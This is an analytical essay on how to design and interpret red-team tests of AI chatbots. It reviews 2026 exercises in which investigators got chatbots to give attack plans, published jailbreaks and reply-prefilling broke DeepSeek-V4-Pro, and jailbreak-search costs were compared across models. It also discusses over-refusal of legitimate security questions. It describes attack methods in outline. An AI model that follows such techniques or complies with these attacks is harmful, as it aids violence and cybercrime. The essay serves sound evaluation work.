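Suppose the bookshop has an advance copy of the detective novel's sequel, which again has eight suspects. The shop's chatbot can discuss the book but mustn't reveal the murderer before publication. The shop could test the chatbot in either of these ways.

| | Weak exercise | Strong exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | None | Fans who run a spoiler website and have a week to spare |
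| Failure | The chatbot names the murderer | The chatbot helps a pair of testers identify the murderer |
| Testers | Two of the shop's engineers, for an afternoon | 20 pairs of keen crime readers, recruited by an outside firm, for a week |
| Method | 500 questions from a list | Any questions they like, with a program to send variations |
| Coverage | Chat in English | Chat in three languages, and the chatbot's stock search |
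| Judge | A language model | Two people who have read the sequel |
| Baseline | None | 20 similar pairs with the blurb and internet search, but no chatbot |
| Release rule | Decided afterwards | No release if the chatbot adds more than 10 percentage points |
| Report | "0% attack success rate" | Methods, costs, conversations and untested risks |

The weak exercise finds no failures, and the shop launches the chatbot. In the strong exercise, 11 of the 20 pairs with the chatbot identify the murderer, compared with 3 of 20 without it. Guessing alone would produce two or three correct answers in each group. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

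The two judges read the conversations of the 11 successful pairs. Six pairs used the stock search, which returned the publisher's plot summary. Three ruled out suspects one at a time in separate conversations, and the other two seem to have guessed. The shop removes the summary and retrains the chatbot to refuse questions that rule out suspects. The nine attacks no longer work, and the chatbot still answers ordinary questions about the book.

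Twenty new pairs then try for a week, and four identify the murderer. That is five percentage points above the baseline, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 23 points, so the chatbot could be raising the success rate by far more than the 10 points the shop allows. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 110 pairs in each group. The shop decides it would be cheaper to keep the sequel out of the chatbot until publication day.

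## What did the exercises of 2026 find, and how far can they be relied on?

Outside organisations published several large exercises in 2026, but none had all the features of the bookshop's stronger exercise: realistic attackers, expert judges and a comparison group without the chatbot. Their results are good evidence that particular safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence about which product is safest or how much danger AI adds.

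### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, one using an explosive device to cause mass casualties and the other attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and published the results under the letters A to D. Each of the four took under 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

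Markus Brinsa, a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) that the investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They started on free versions and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. Their first prompts came from government, non-profit and academic sources, and failed on all four platforms. They then based each new message on the last answer, and got past the safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. They would have given up on any platform that produced no feasible information within 24 working hours.

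GAO would have reported no failures on any platform if it had stopped after the prewritten prompts. The same investigators got the opposite result on the same products once they could adapt.

Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point. One company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the day after the test, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. Late enforcement might stop an attacker who already has the plan from getting further help.

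GAO's judges were better qualified than those in most exercises. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and visited some of the places the platforms had suggested. They found that one answer put roads in the wrong place and another ignored high walls that would have blocked the view, as Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO did not check every step, for reasons of safety and time. It called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it, which is a lower standard than showing that the attack would succeed.

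An even stronger check would have included some plans with deliberate errors to see whether the experts noticed. Panfilov and colleagues found that some models write convincing but false answers to harmful requests, so judges need to be able to spot them.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google said that the tests used earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. It also said that it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The improvements may well be real, but GAO's tests can't confirm them. Testers could start to check them by repeating the old prompts on the new models, and new investigators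 could then make their own attempts.

### Why GAO's results don't rank the platforms

Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and the design of the exercise supports its objection. Two of the four platforms faced each scenario, and none faced both. If one platform had given a vaguer plan than another that faced a different scenario, the cause might have been better safeguards or a harder scenario. This problem doesn't arise between platforms that faced the same scenario, but all four produced plans, and GAO withheld the names.

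GAO also tested each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes. The rule of three has a counterpart for tests that all succeed. If *n* independent tests succeed, the 95% lower bound on the true success rate, *p*, is given by

*p*^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a single platform, *n* is 1 and the lower bound is 5%, so another team of investigators might succeed almost every time or only occasionally. Treating the four tests as independent samples of how popular chatbots behave raises the bound to 47%, but that higher bound does not apply to any individual chatbot.

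A fair comparison would need several teams to try both scenarios on every platform, each starting afresh so that tricks learned on one platform didn't help with the next. Five teams for each combination would mean 40 tests. The teams should record how long each test took, because if every test succeeds, the success rate can't show how the platforms differ.

The 12-hour limit is also hard to apply to other people. An investigator posing as a beginner on the platform still has an investigator's skills, and GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said that a terrorist could get a concrete playbook in less than 12 hours. The tests show that GAO's investigators could do this, but they didn't measure how many would-be terrorists could.

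### How much the platforms added

In the summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but adds that the platforms combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim of added risk is plausible, but GAO's four tests didn't include anyone making the same plans without AI, so they measured only planning with AI.

GAO's result would be the same whether the chatbot saved attackers a little time or made new attacks possible. Suppose people with a chatbot take 10 hours to write a workable plan. If people with a search engine take 30 hours, the chatbot has saved a determined attacker 20 hours. If they take 300 hours and half of them give up, the chatbot has made attacks possible that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

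Planning may not be the hardest part of an attack either. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports an AI company's disclosure that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases show that people try to misuse chatbots for violence, but the model's help wasn't enough in Yemen, and it's unclear whether the gunmen needed AI.

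A human uplift evaluation would supply the missing comparison, especially if experts marked the plans without knowing which group wrote them. GAO could have built one around its investigators and experts, but it would have needed far more than four tests.

### An old jailbreak for a new DeepSeek model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used DeepSeek's official programming interface to send the model requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model blocked every direct request, but the three attacks they then tried succeeded on between 98% and 100% of requests in every domain.

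| Attack | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak for the previous model | 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| Another jailbreak prompt | 45 minutes | The message and the system prompt | 99.6% |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 150 minutes | The message, the system prompt and the start of the reply | 99.6% |

The jailbreak in the first row is the most important result because someone had already shared it on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. DeepSeek had either not trained the new model to resist it or had tried and failed. A simple regression test before release would have revealed the problem. The third row shows that a 2026 model can still have the weakness Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2, where a model continues a harmful answer once someone has started it.

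Many older jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, so a high success rate could include many useless replies. Struppek and colleagues report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. That makes real danger more likely, although a model that is good at chemistry in general may still answer a particular harmful question incorrectly.

They give neither the number of requests nor the judge, and they report no reply from DeepSeek. A rate of 99.6% would fit 249 successes in 250 requests, for example. Judge error could matter, especially if the judge counted any attempt to comply as a success, but it can't easily explain the contrast between total refusal and almost total compliance. The exercise is strong evidence that low-effort attacks almost eliminate the model's refusals. It is weaker evidence of how many of the answers a criminal could use.

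Struppek and colleagues argue that open weights make the problem worse because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. This helps attackers with little skill most, since skilled ones could remove the safety training by fine-tuning even without a jailbreak. DeepSeek could still add a filter to its own service.

The added risk depends on what the model can do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the same model in April 2026 and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. On that estimate, someone who jailbroke it that month got roughly the help the best models could have given in August 2025. The estimate combines many benchmarks, so the gap could be larger or smaller in biology or hacking.

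### What it costs to find a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI's next exercise was better suited to comparing developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a program to recombine them. They used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on over 75% of a domain's harmful requests. They then estimated how much an attacker using their program would have to spend to find one for each model.

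Developing a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked in every domain tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok 4.5 for cyber misuse alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

Because each model faced the same attacks, the gap between $58 and $14,000 is good evidence of a real difference in safeguards, which GAO's design could not have shown. The exact figures are less reliable. The $14,000 comes from a search that found nothing, so like the upper bound from a clean test, it applies only to attacks of the kind tested. The program built its attacks from popular techniques, so a developer that had trained its model or filters on those techniques would do well here but might do worse against new ones.

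The headline costs also assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it assumed an attacker with real expertise. The costs are also for finding a jailbreak, and once someone posts it online, as happened with DeepSeek-V3.2, everyone else can use it for almost nothing.

Claude and ChatGPT gave GAO's investigators attack plans in the spring, but the Claude and GPT models on the leaderboard resisted everything FAR.AI tried in July. These results are compatible because the tests differed. GAO's investigators needed only one plan and had hours to steer each conversation towards it. FAR.AI may have tested newer versions, and it was looking for a single attack that would work on most requests in a domain, so the $14,000 isn't the price of one harmful answer.

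FAR.AI says developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a model with its predecessor, which makes it hard to compare companies. For example, of the tests described earlier, OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra measured the model's training without the product's filters, while Anthropic's 1,700 hours of red-teaming mostly measured a filter, so neither shows which company's finished product is harder to misuse.

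### Scale's cyber-misuse prompts

Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli report a September test of six models on 1,849 prompts. People wrote the prompts to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. A language model judged the responses and recorded a violation if a response was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

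The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%. With this many prompts, the margin of sampling error on the 44% is about two percentage points if the prompts are independent. The judge's errors could matter more. It can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the two best models' harmless responses, or their rates would have been higher, but it may have made more errors on the open-weight model. The two best models probably refused most of the prompts, and refusals are easy to judge. A model that answers more often produces many more borderline responses, such as code that could serve either an attacker or a defender.

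Oathout and colleagues conclude that open-weight models answer much of what frontier models refuse. The 44% rate supports this for only one open-weight model, the worst of the six, and other open-weight models might do better. The closed models also differed widely. If the worst closed model's rate was close to 16%, it was at least 16 times that of the two best, while the open-weight model's rate was less than three times that of the worst closed model. A buyer who knows only that a model is closed therefore knows little about how well it resists misuse.

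Scale has two commercial interests in the results. Oathout and colleagues present the test alongside an account of Scale's red-teaming work for clients, so a result that shows a need for red-teaming helps Scale sell that service. Its clients also include frontier labs, which benefit from a finding that closed models are safer. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are reasons to want an independent team to repeat the test.

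The test also falls short of the company's own advice. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations, testing models as agents that write and run code, and having cyber experts judge what the agent builds. The test instead used 1,849 single-message prompts, and a language model marked the answers. This matters because attackers already use agents. Oathout and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

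Their advice on refusals is more persuasive. They count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too, because most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students or defenders. They also argue that refusing basic questions protects nobody, since an attacker can use a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for questions that many models can answer, such as how a port scanner finds open connections on a network, but less convincing for tasks that only the best models can do. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. When abilities grow this quickly, a model eight months behind may be a poor substitute.

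### How a model can pass nearly every test and still fail

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and told the agency that three of them (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. One of the companies, which FedScoop doesn't name, told GAO that about a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

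OpenAI's count and GAO's verdict can both be right, because one describes single responses and the other a whole attempt. If every response had an independent 0.9% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 325 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0092)^325 ≈ 0.95

Real conversations aren't independent, and a skilled tester can do better than chance by building on whatever has worked so far. A plan can also come from several answers that each seem acceptable, just as the answers to three yes-or-no questions identified the murderer in the bookshop example. GAO has not published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the plan came from three bad answers alone or whether many of the "harmless" ones contributed. OpenAI also judged harm by company policy, while GAO judged it by whether the information would help someone carry out an attack.

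Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 93.5 out of 100 on a jailbreak benchmark that uses two well-known attacks, PAIR and GCG, but FAR.AI's three attacks on the model succeeded almost every time. A benchmark score is an average over the attacks its designers included, so a model can score well and still be vulnerable to an attacker, who needs only one attack that works.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise a request, and a model always refuses with 990 of them and always complies with the other ten. A benchmark that picks disguises at random will correctly report a 1% attack success rate, but that rate doesn't measure the attacker's effort. An attacker who tries the disguises in random order will find a working one after about 91 attempts on average, and can then use it for every later request. An attacker who copies one of the ten from a post online needs only one attempt.

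The rate per response is the better figure for a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will see a harmful answer, provided that the test prompts resemble real use. To judge the risk from a determined attacker, the developer needs to know how long the first success takes, how many later requests the same method works on, and whether anyone notices in the meantime. Even the two best models in Scale's test may have failed on as many as 18 of the 1,849 prompts, and an attacker who knew which prompts those were would start with them.
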